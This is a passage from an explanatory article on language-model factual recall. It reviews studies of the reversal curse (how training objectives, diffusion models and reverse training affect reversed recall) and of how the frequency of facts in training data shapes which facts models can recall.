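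Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. They suspect it included fewer sentences that mention the parent first. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which would make it less willing to answer questions about celebrities' parents. But the Llama-1 models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation.

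The design also favours the first question, because the 1,573 pairs include only parents whom GPT-4 had already named correctly. GPT-4's score for parents on these pairs is therefore 100%, so the 79% and 33% scores do not cover the same set of facts. The second question also starts from a much rarer name, and this rarity, which Betker pointed out in Pfeiffer's case, could account for part of the gap.

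A test with famous books avoids some of these problems. Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* and asked for either the next sentence or the preceding one. It got the next sentence right in 65.9% of cases and the preceding one in 0.8%. Both questions concern the same sentences, which appear in the same order in every normal copy of the novel, so additional copies would not supply the reverse order. This test and the one with celebrities used the GPT-4 of 2023, so they provide little evidence about how later models behave.

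### Recent models, with and without reasoning

By 2026 the gap was much smaller, at least for facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. For each fact, a direct question asked for the name that came later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asked for the name that came first. For example, the band Oasis played their first gig at a club called the Boardwalk. The direct question asks where Oasis first played, and the reverse question asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

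The researchers also checked whether each model had stored the fact. They gave it the original passage up to just before the object and asked it either to continue the passage or to answer a direct question about what came next. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either prompt were correct. Among the stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions without step-by-step reasoning. All 13 models except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse on reverse questions, including all four sizes of Gemma-3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

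Reasoning before answering almost closed the gap between direct and reverse questions. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions, to about 95%, and by 19 points on reverse questions, to about 93%. Someone using GPT-5 with reasoning on would therefore rarely notice the reversal curse on facts like these.

This result is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33%, because the facts, the questions and the scoring all differ. Calderon and colleagues drew their facts from Wikipedia and kept only those with a unique answer in both directions, whereas many of the celebrities' parents are obscure. The improvement between the two models could therefore be smaller than the difference between the figures.

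The check for stored facts also gives direct questions an advantage, because both require the model to produce the object. This hardly matters for GPT-5 and other leading models, which had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But the smallest Gemma-3 model failed to store about 85% of them, so its results cover a small selection that favours direct questions. The gap in small models may partly reflect this selection, so it is risky to infer a trend with size.

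### How a model can answer without generalising

If a model's training text contains a fact in both orders, it can learn each order separately. In an online discussion, a member of Berglund's team suggested that, for this reason, the reversal curse probably matters little in practice. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this idea with controlled experiments in which accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical once the training data contained both orders.

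The earlier example with one million facts shows how this could make the curse seem to disappear. Suppose that all the mentions in that example are in the usual order, and that the text also contains one reversed mention of a fact for every ten ordinary ones. Suppose also that a model learns each order separately, never inferring one from the other, and that the number of questions about each fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the text.

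| Exposures needed | Mentions in the usual order | Correct on direct questions | Correct on reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 81% | 65% |
| 10 | 100 million | 97% | 81% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 100% | 97% |

A larger model that needs to see a fact only 10 times in a given order to learn it in that order answers 81% of the reversed questions, up from 65%, although it has no new ability to reverse a fact. The gap between questions in the usual order and reversed questions stays at 16 points if only the model grows, but shrinks to about 3 points if the amount of text grows too. The model has then learned every fact on the test in the usual order, so it can improve only on the reversed questions. None of these models would correctly answer a reversed question about a fact that the text never gives in reverse.

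A model can also answer a reversed question by checking candidates in the usual order. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a subject A given an object B is

P(A | B) ∝ P(A) × P(B | A)

A model learns P(B | A) from text in which A comes first. A model asked which band first played at the Boardwalk could answer by going through several bands from Manchester, recalling where each first played, and choosing the one that matches. This requires no stored link from the club to the band, but the candidates must include the right band.

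Multiple-choice questions supply such a list. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models several possible answers, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions and only failed to recall the answer. But a model that had learned only the usual order could produce the same result by checking which of the listed bands it associates with the Boardwalk, so the multiple-choice results are weak evidence about what the parameters encode in the reverse direction.

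The benefit of reasoning can be interpreted in the same two ways. Reasoning helped models designed for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall reliably, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The answers also became more consistent, so the improvement did not come from making more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps a model find a fact it has stored. But for reverse questions, listing candidates and checking each one would produce the same pattern, because a model can recognise the right candidate only if it has stored the fact in the usual order.

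Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one if it first wrote down the given verse's number, such as 9:5, then subtracted one and recited verse 9:4. They attribute this to the many online copies of the Bible in which numbers appear both before and after the verses. The model could then go from the verse to its number, and from the new number to the earlier verse, each in an order found in the training text. This method would not work for a novel whose sentences are not numbered.

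Even when a model answers a reversed question correctly without reasoning, it may not have connected the two directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that could answer reversed questions because a different training method had required them to predict the first name as well as the second. They compared the models' internal activity as they recalled a fact in each direction. The two patterns should have been similar if the models had stored a single fact usable in both directions, but they were far apart. A linear classifier also failed to find a consistent transformation from one direction to the other, although a more complicated transformation might exist. These models seem to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction.

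## Is the order of mention the cause of the reversal curse, or the training objective?

A model trained on "A is B" might fail on "B is A" because A always comes first in the data. The cause might also be next-token prediction, which trains a model only to predict later words from earlier ones. Ordinary training combines the two. To separate them, researchers have changed either the objective or the sentences while keeping the other fixed.

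### Why learning one order can leave the other unchanged

Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the ‘Reversal Curse’ via Training Dynamics*, traced the failure to the individual steps of training. In the simplest case they consider, a model stores one number, w(x, y), for each ordered pair of tokens. The larger this number, the more strongly x predicts y as the next token:

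P(y | x) = e^w(x, y) / Σ_v e^w(x, v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the model trains on "Alice" followed by "Bob". One training step of size η has these effects:

- w(Alice, Bob) rises by η × (1 − P(Bob | Alice)).
- w(Alice, v) falls by η × P(v | Alice) for every other token v.
- w(Bob, v) stays the same for every token v.

The probability of "Alice" after "Bob" depends only on the numbers w(Bob, v), so it can't change. With a vocabulary of four names, all numbers starting at zero and a step size of 1, every name starts with a probability of 25%. After one step, the probability of "Bob" after "Alice" rises to about 48%, while the probability of "Alice" after "Bob" is still 25%. With further steps, the first probability approaches 100% and the second stays at 25%.

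In a real transformer, different tokens share parameters, so learning one order could affect the other. Zhu and colleagues proved that this does not happen in a simplified one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero. The probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained order but never exceeds 1/M in the reverse order, where M is the vocabulary size. This holds even if the training data contain many other pairs in both orders.

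The proof covers only single-token names, but an experiment with a 24-layer transformer gave the same result. The model trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten runs, its predictions for the missing order were no better than random guesses.

This explains why extra capacity did not help the larger models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned. However much capacity a model has, storing the link from Bob to Alice does not lower its next-token prediction loss on "Alice's husband is Bob". But Zhu and colleagues point out that if the loss function rewarded both directions, a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

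### The same sentences with a different objective

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used GLM, a family of models that can be trained with either next-token prediction or blank infilling. In blank infilling, the training procedure hides a stretch of text and the model predicts it from the words on both sides. If the name is hidden in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the model has to predict it from the description, even though the name comes first.

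"An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse" describes fine-tuning GLM and Llama models on the invented people from Berglund's experiments, always with the name first. It also introduces BICO, which adapts blank infilling to Llama. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Description from name | Name from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion | Next-token prediction | 69.3% | 0.0% |
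| GLM, 2 billion | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Next-token prediction | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion | Next-token prediction | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion | Next-token prediction | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 13 billion | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The GLM results are the clearest evidence that the objective matters, because the pretrained model and the sentences stayed the same and only the fine-tuning objective changed. Some reverse scores are higher than the forward ones because, as in Berglund's experiments, names are easier to match exactly.

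BICO lets each token attend to the words on both sides of it during fine-tuning. It hides 15% of the tokens and by default uses ordinary next-token prediction in half of the training steps. Afterwards the model generates text from left to right as usual, so the improvement of about 70 points came from the change in training.

BICO worked less well when the description came first in training. It made the correct description more probable but hardly increased the number of exact answers. On mathematics problems that required reasoning backwards from the answer, accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

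Hiding words is also not enough if the training procedure hides too few of them. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the fact that the probability of two tokens can be written in two ways:

P(x_1, x_2) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) = P(x_2) × P(x_1 | x_2)

The products P(x_1)P(x_2 | x_1) and P(x_2)P(x_1 | x_2) are equal for any probability distribution. But next-token prediction trains a model only on the factors in the first product, and the model can get those right while its estimate of P(x_1 | x_2) is badly wrong. On this view, the reversal curse is one case of a general failure to predict text in an order that training did not use.

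If training always hides a small, fixed share of the tokens, a long name is rarely hidden completely, and the model can guess the missing part from the rest of the name. Kitouni and colleagues therefore varied the share at random between 0% and 100%. In a test that matched two-token keys with two-token values, a model trained on next-token prediction scored 100% in the trained order and 0% in reverse. A model trained with a fixed share hidden scored 21% in the trained order and 22% in reverse, and one trained with a varying share hidden scored 100% in both orders.

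The benefit was much smaller on text from Wikipedia. Models with 100 million parameters scored 14% on forward questions and 4.3% on backward ones when trained with next-token prediction, and 11% and 7.9% when trained with a varying share of the text hidden. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, scored 21% on forward questions but only about 5% on backward ones after ordinary fine-tuning. Its backward score was about the same before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning seems to have barely helped it answer backward questions.

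Coda-Forno and colleagues changed two masking methods so that training never hid the entity that came first in the fact. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets they tested this way. The model therefore has to learn to predict the first entity, and being able to use words on both sides is not enough. With this prediction included, a BERT model with 340 million parameters reached 86.4% on invented celebrities, and Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters reached 45.0%. The two models differ in much more than size, but the BERT result shows that good reverse recall doesn't require a large model.

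### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models use this kind of training on a large scale. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to recover them. To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in the tokens over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

*LLaDA*, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, had a much smaller gap between the two directions than conventional models in a test with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports these scores:

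| Model | Next line | Preceding line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's gap is smaller mostly because it scored lower at giving the next line. It was only 4.4 points better than Qwen2.5 at giving the preceding line. The three models also had different training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the objective than the one between the two versions of GLM.

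The training objective may not fully explain why diffusion models do better. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* uses the example "Power is Knowledge". When training hides "Power", the model learns to fill a gap before "Knowledge". A reversed question, "Knowledge is …", puts the gap after "Knowledge", an arrangement the model was not directly trained on.

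In a one-layer model, the amount that "Knowledge" adds to the score for "Power" is

α × Y(Power, Knowledge)

Here Y is the strength of the stored link between the two words, and α is the attention from the gap to "Knowledge". With the relative position encoding common in current models, position affects α but not Y. Training on one arrangement strengthens Y, and the other arrangement can use the same link as long as attention still reaches the right word. The analysis shows that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated. Experiments with the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream showed patterns consistent with this.

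With absolute position encoding, a word's representation includes its place in the sentence, so the stored link would generally depend on position too. The network's design therefore affects how far learning transfers, even when the objective trains the necessary prediction.

### Changing the sentences and keeping next-token prediction

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and in reverse. Reversing every word scrambles names, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". In a test with artificial names, word reversal scored 95.8% on two-word names but only 2.0% on five-word names. One variant kept the words of each name in order, and another cut the text into random chunks and reversed only the order of the chunks.

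Both versions worked well on invented people whose names came first in training. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy in giving the name from the description rose from 0% to 85.0% with intact names and to 96.3% with random chunks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0% to 89.7% and 99.0%, respectively. When descriptions came first, accuracy in giving the description from the name was only about 6% at both sizes with intact names, because the long descriptions were still scrambled. With random chunks of up to 25 tokens, it was about 70%.

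The gains were much smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and another on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. Reverse training raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6% when the model was given a parent and had to name the celebrity child. However, the model was generally poor at this kind of question, and the ordinary version named a celebrity's parent only 1.6% of the time.

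Reverse training shows that the distinction between data and objective depends partly on how we describe the training. Predicting a reversed text from left to right amounts to predicting the original text from right to left, chunk by chunk. The masking method that Coda-Forno and colleagues used with Gemma-3 can also be described as a change to either one. It puts a copy of the sentence with gaps before the complete one, so the model can learn to predict "Alice" after reading "Bob" while still using next-token prediction.

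Golovneva and colleagues argue that collecting more ordinary text would not remove the reversal curse. The frequencies of facts are roughly Zipfian, so many facts occur only once or a few times, and a fact that occurs once can appear in only one order. Suppose one mention in ten uses the less common order, independently of the others. The chance that a fact with n mentions never appears in that order is then 0.9^n, which is 90% for one mention, 35% for ten and about 0.003% for a hundred.

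A larger training set includes both orders of many facts that appear in only one order in a smaller set, but it also adds new facts with very few mentions. The reversal curse would then affect more obscure facts instead of disappearing. Even a fairly common fact could still appear in only one order if many of its mentions are copies of the same page.

Developers could also add the missing reversed statements to the training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that explicit reversals can help, but may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases by hand. They cite *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) among the work on such additions.

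Ma and colleagues obtained reverse recall without reversed facts and without changing the objective. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples, using three kinds of statement:

1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

These statements don't directly identify Bob's wife, but they give "Alice's husband" and "Bob" the same name, so the model can transfer what it has learned about the wife of one to the other. Ma and colleagues used this method to reach the 50% success rate on reversed questions mentioned earlier. They also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data.

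The method is fragile. With "The name of Alice is Alice" as the second statement, the model never learned the reverse direction. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number but only about 10% for three-token names. Some models also learned a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Even so, the result shows that a model can learn the reverse direction through left-to-right prediction. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the weights stayed one-sided because nothing else in the training data connected the two directions.

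### Is the reverse link missing or only hard to recall?

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, argue that models learn the connection between a name and a description but have difficulty recalling it backwards. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters on descriptions of the same kind of invented people. When names had come first in training, the models scored at most 3.9% at producing the name from the description, but between 64.8% and 78.3% at choosing it from four names, where guessing would give 25%.

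The results for people whose descriptions came first cast doubt on this interpretation. The models scored at least 84.6% when they had to produce the name, but only 22% to 31% when they chose it from four options. If they had stored a link that worked in both directions, choosing the name should not have been harder than producing it.

Lin and colleagues found a likely reason by asking four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing. In 70% to 97% of the questions that gave a description, the recalled fact began with a name. The models seem to go through the names and recall a description for each, which works if names came first in training but fails if descriptions did. Lin and colleagues report the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

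A model can therefore choose the right name using only what it learned in the trained order, as in the earlier example of the bands and the Boardwalk.

In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, Betker also treats the curse as a problem of recall. He compares it to struggling to remember an actor's name from a face, although he can often picture the face from the name. This informal comparison fits real people with obscure names better than the invented people, because the models processed the invented names and descriptions equally often in fine-tuning and still failed when the order was reversed.

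*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers another explanation. As Ma and colleagues summarise it, the paper conjectures that the curse results from inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts. If a model represents "Alice" differently when it reads the name than when it produces it, learning about one need not affect the other. This would fit the experiment with couples, where a statement such as "The name of Bob is Bob" connects the name as read with the name as an answer. Both papers also found that entities with fewer tokens are easier to reverse.

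A model may not need a single, consistent representation to answer correctly. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Kitouni and colleagues saw more regular structure when training hid a varying share of the tokens, but they judged this from two-dimensional plots of a small artificial task. A binding problem could contribute to the curse, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for an effect of the training objective.

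### What a claim about model size has to specify

Training data that states facts in one order produces the reversal curse only when the model is trained to predict text from left to right, and even then other sentences in the data can weaken it. Saying that the curse occurs at every model size is therefore incomplete without specifying the training objective. When models were trained with next-token prediction on facts that appeared in one order, with nothing else to connect the two directions, reverse accuracy stayed near zero up to 175 billion parameters. A model of 2 billion parameters trained with blank infilling on the same sentences reached 88%.

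The effect of size on recall under other objectives is less clear. From the smaller to the larger model, reverse accuracy fell by 14 points for GLM and rose by about 3 points for Llama with BICO. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

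## How far does frequency decide which facts a model can recall?

Whether a model learns a fact, and so can recall it in either order, depends heavily on how often the training text contains it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) carried out the classic study of this effect, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question in two standard factual sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the training documents that support the answer, then compared the counts with the accuracy of models of many sizes.

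### Counting the documents behind an answer

One of their examples is the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", to which the answer is Florence. A search for the word "Dante" would also find other people called Dante and would miss documents that call the poet Alighieri. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database of people, places and things. The count for a question takes four steps:

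1. Link the names in every training document, and record which documents mention each entity. For 2.1 terabytes of text, this took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. Link the names in the question and its accepted answers. The accepted answers here are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy", and the most common entity among them is Florence.
3. If the question names several entities, choose the one that shares the most documents with the answer.
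4. Count the documents that mention both entities, here Dante and Florence.

Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a relevant document count of zero because those zeros were probably caused by linking errors, so the study does not cover facts that are absent from the training text.

The researchers read one randomly chosen document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, to check how often such documents state the fact. The document contained enough information to answer the question in 33% of cases and some relevant information in another 27%, which gives a precision of about 60%. At the 33% rate, a count of 300 relevant documents includes about 100 that answer the question. If this proportion were the same for all facts, it would only shift the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic scale, without changing its shape.

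### Accuracy from ten documents to ten thousand

Kandpal and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and the BLOOM family, with 560 million to 176 billion. Each prompt contained four solved questions and no background text. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with 10 relevant training documents to above 55% on questions with 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in every model they tested, and results on Natural Questions were similar.

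Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. The smallest model therefore had difficulty even with very common facts.

The number of documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's, also correlated with accuracy. But when the two entities shared fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. For example, Dante's fame would not help a model recall an obscure fact about him. The two counts seem to correlate with accuracy overall only because well-known entities also appear together more often.

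Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered, and scored one person's answer against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models. The rare questions are therefore unlikely to have been confusing or to have had disputed answers. However, these people could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so the test can't show whether people would also find the rare questions harder to answer from memory.

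Another test gave the GPT-Neo models a passage of about 300 words that contained the answer, which made the comparison with people fairer. With the passage, the models' accuracy also fell as the number of relevant documents rose, roughly as people's did. The models could therefore handle questions about rare facts when the answer was in the prompt, which suggests that without it they had trouble recalling those facts.

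### Retraining without the documents

These results are correlations. To test causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every relevant document for those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on what was left.

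The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only slightly worse on questions that had few. The first model had answered few of the rare questions correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose. If it had answered 10 out of 100 questions correctly, for example, the loss could be at most 10 points, compared with 60 points if it had answered 60 correctly. The smaller loss therefore doesn't mean that rare facts depend less on their documents.

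The second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which weakens the test. Kandpal and colleagues tried to correct for this by examining only questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model could do worse on those too. Comparing the results with those for equally common facts whose documents had stayed in C4 would have separated the effect of the deletions from that of the shorter training. Since the overall decline was slight and the loss on common facts was large, the deletions probably account for most of that loss.

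Deleting all the documents reduces the count to zero, so the experiment shows that the documents matter but not how much accuracy each additional one adds. Gu and colleagues directly varied how often invented biographies appeared and found a threshold, though in much smaller models.

### The forecast of a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They took the questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay close to a straight line:

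accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, and b is the gain in accuracy each time the model becomes ten times larger. The fit had an R² of 0.98, which means that the line accounted for 98% of the variance. The size needed to reach a given accuracy is then

N = 10^((target accuracy − a) / b)

A BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 (one quintillion) parameters to match people or a strong system trained specifically for the task. This is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10^15 (one quadrillion), as its example. The appendix shows similar trend lines for TriviaQA and GPT-Neo, and the size needed differs from case to case.

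Such large differences arise easily because the slope of the line affects the exponent. Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters scores 10% and the target is 34%. If each tenfold increase in size adds 6 points, reaching the target requires 10^15 parameters. At 4 points it requires 10^17, and at 3 points, half the original slope, it requires 10^19, which is 10,000 times as many.

The forecast also goes far beyond the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the line extends to models several million times larger than that. A good fit within the tested range is weak evidence about models so far outside it. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the trend must eventually level off.

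Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found an S-shaped curve instead. They tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and described the quality of recall as

recall quality = S(a + b × log N + c × log F)

where S is an S-shaped function, F is how well the training data represent a topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Size and frequency alone explained 60% of the variance across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within individual families. The lower part of an S-shaped curve becomes steeper as it rises, so a straight line fitted there would exaggerate the size needed, which is one way in which larger models could do better than the forecast.

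The forecast also assumes that only the model grows. Collecting more text would raise the document counts, but Kandpal and colleagues expected this to help little. If the increase for the largest BLOOM model is spread evenly over the three tenfold steps from 10 to 10,000 documents, each step adds about 10 points, so five times as many documents would add about 7 points.

More varied sources may not help much either. The researchers ranked the TriviaQA questions by relevant document count in each of five text collections, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually among the rarer ones in the others. Frequencies are uneven even within a familiar category. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, an openly documented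 language model, and found a Zipfian distribution, with a few mentioned very often and many much less often.

### Wikipedia page views as a substitute

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured the popularity of a question's subject by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. This measure requires neither the training data nor the answer. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations such as occupation, director and place of birth, and tested ten models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 families.

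Models answered more accurately about popular subjects for almost every relation. The correlation between the logarithm of popularity and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and roughly 0.4 for davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. A small model that fails on most questions, whether or not the subject is popular, shows little variation in accuracy for popularity to explain, so the stronger correlation doesn't mean that the larger model needs to see a fact more often to recall it.

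Accuracy rose with model size for subjects with more than about 10,000 monthly views, but stayed roughly constant for less popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and davinci-003 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can learn somewhat less popular facts, but that no practical size would let them learn much less popular ones.

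Some of these correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer nationality from a person's name, and it can do fairly well on questions about colour by answering "red". Accuracy was high on questions that asked which country something was in, and it showed no trend with popularity. Guessing also makes it hard to tell when a model has learned a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that text about other facts can support an educated guess, so it measures recall as a function of the number of exposures instead of looking for a single point at which the model learns the fact.

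Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, describe larger models as highly beneficial for rare facts. The two groups tested different kinds of facts and different ranges of model size. A fact with fewer than 100 relevant documents can still concern a well-known subject, and Mallen and colleagues report that Natural Questions mostly asks about popular subjects. The step from 6 billion to 20 billion parameters is also small compared with the full range of BLOOM models, so on a logarithmic scale one would expect only a modest gain.

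Even so, page views were useful for deciding when a model should look something up. Mallen and colleagues built a system that searched Wikipedia only when the subject's popularity was below a threshold, which they set separately for each relation. For davinci-003, always searching with one retrieval method corrected 17% of the answers on PopQA but made another 10% wrong, usually because the search returned the wrong passage. The best selective system reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. With another retrieval method, davinci-003 did best when it searched for only about 40% of the questions, while the smaller models needed to search for almost all of them.

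### Which measure of frequency predicts best

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared several predictors of factual recall on the same models. They trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the English Wikipedia and linked the entities throughout it, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. When they tested the largest model on PopQA, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of its accuracy, ahead of counts of either one alone and page views. This was also true of models trained on broader data.

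Across the three models, increasing size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts with at least 100 such passages but had little effect on recall of rarer ones. This agrees with the results of Mallen and colleagues, although all three models are small.

Frequency still left much unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues compared copies of the 1-billion-parameter model saved 20,000 training steps apart. Between copies, the model learned 8% of the facts that occurred only 1 to 10 times in that interval and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred more than 1,000 times. The wording of the mentions may partly explain this. Among the most frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of mentions that named both the subject and the answer explicitly, as in "Donald Trump" instead of "the 47th president".

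Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the name used in the question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same fact under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test on PopQA, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of cases. A model that gets a single question wrong may therefore still be able to recall the fact under another name.

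Nishida and colleagues then separated the frequency of an entity under all its names from the frequency of the particular name in the question. They calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one frequency predicts accuracy after controlling for the other. For questions that used the subject's usual name, the partial correlation for entity frequency was between 0.10 and 0.20 in all ten models with known training data, which ranged from 410 million to 32 billion parameters. The frequency of the name itself added almost nothing. Mentions of a person under other names seem to help a model answer questions that use the usual one.

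These correlations are small partly because the two frequencies overlap heavily, so they understate the total effect of frequency. They show no consistent trend with model size. Over all questions, the partial correlation for the entity rose from 0.107 to 0.142 between the smallest and largest Pythia models, but fell from 0.132 to 0.064 between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models.

### Right answers from frequent company

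A model can also answer correctly without having learned the relation if the two names often appear together in its training data. For example, it can complete "Paris is the capital of" by naming the country it most associates with Paris, but this method would also produce "France" after "Paris is not the capital of". The retraining experiment can't show whether a model learned the relation or only the association, because deleting the documents removes both.

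Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to measure this habit without retraining. They tested 32 models that fill in hidden words, including 27 BERT models, and used both true statements and altered ones like the negated example about Paris. They estimated the effect with a standard formula from causal statistics:

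P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

X is whether an object, such as France, is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model names that object. Z is how often the subject and object appear in the same sentence, grouped into five ranges, and "do" means that X is set from outside instead of observed. The formula compares cases within each range, then averages the results, weighting each range by its share of pairs. Suppose there were only two ranges, and that being the most frequent object raised the chance of being named by 10 points among rare pairs and 40 points among common ones. If 80% of pairs were rare, the average effect would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 points.

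The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. The last column gives the same kind of estimate for the object that appears most often with a phrase, regardless of the subject.

| Model | Most frequent object for the subject | Most frequent object for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.54 | 12.42 |
| BERT-large | 19.81 | 9.27 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.51 | 3.10 |
| ALBERT-large | 13.95 | 8.15 |
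| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.18 | 6.69 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.52 | 6.47 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.83 | 16.62 |

The subject's most frequent object had almost no effect in versions of these models with random parameters, so the effect comes from training. The effect also varied greatly between relations. In one group of 25 BERT models, it averaged close to zero for occupations and nearly 58 points for capitals.

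The four ALBERT models show no clear trend with size, so larger models of this kind do not seem to depend less on association. More surprisingly, Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same collections as BERT, yet the object that appears most often with a subject had less than a third of the effect it had in BERT-base. They suggest that the cause may be an additional training task, about pairs of sentences, that BERT and ALBERT have and RoBERTa lacks.

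The estimates depend on the assumption that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the co-occurrence and the model's answer, which they could not test. The retraining experiment does not need this assumption, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the documents. Together, they are strong evidence that co-occurrence affects answers, and weaker evidence that a correct answer reflects knowledge of the relation.

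### Frequency and the form in which a model stores facts

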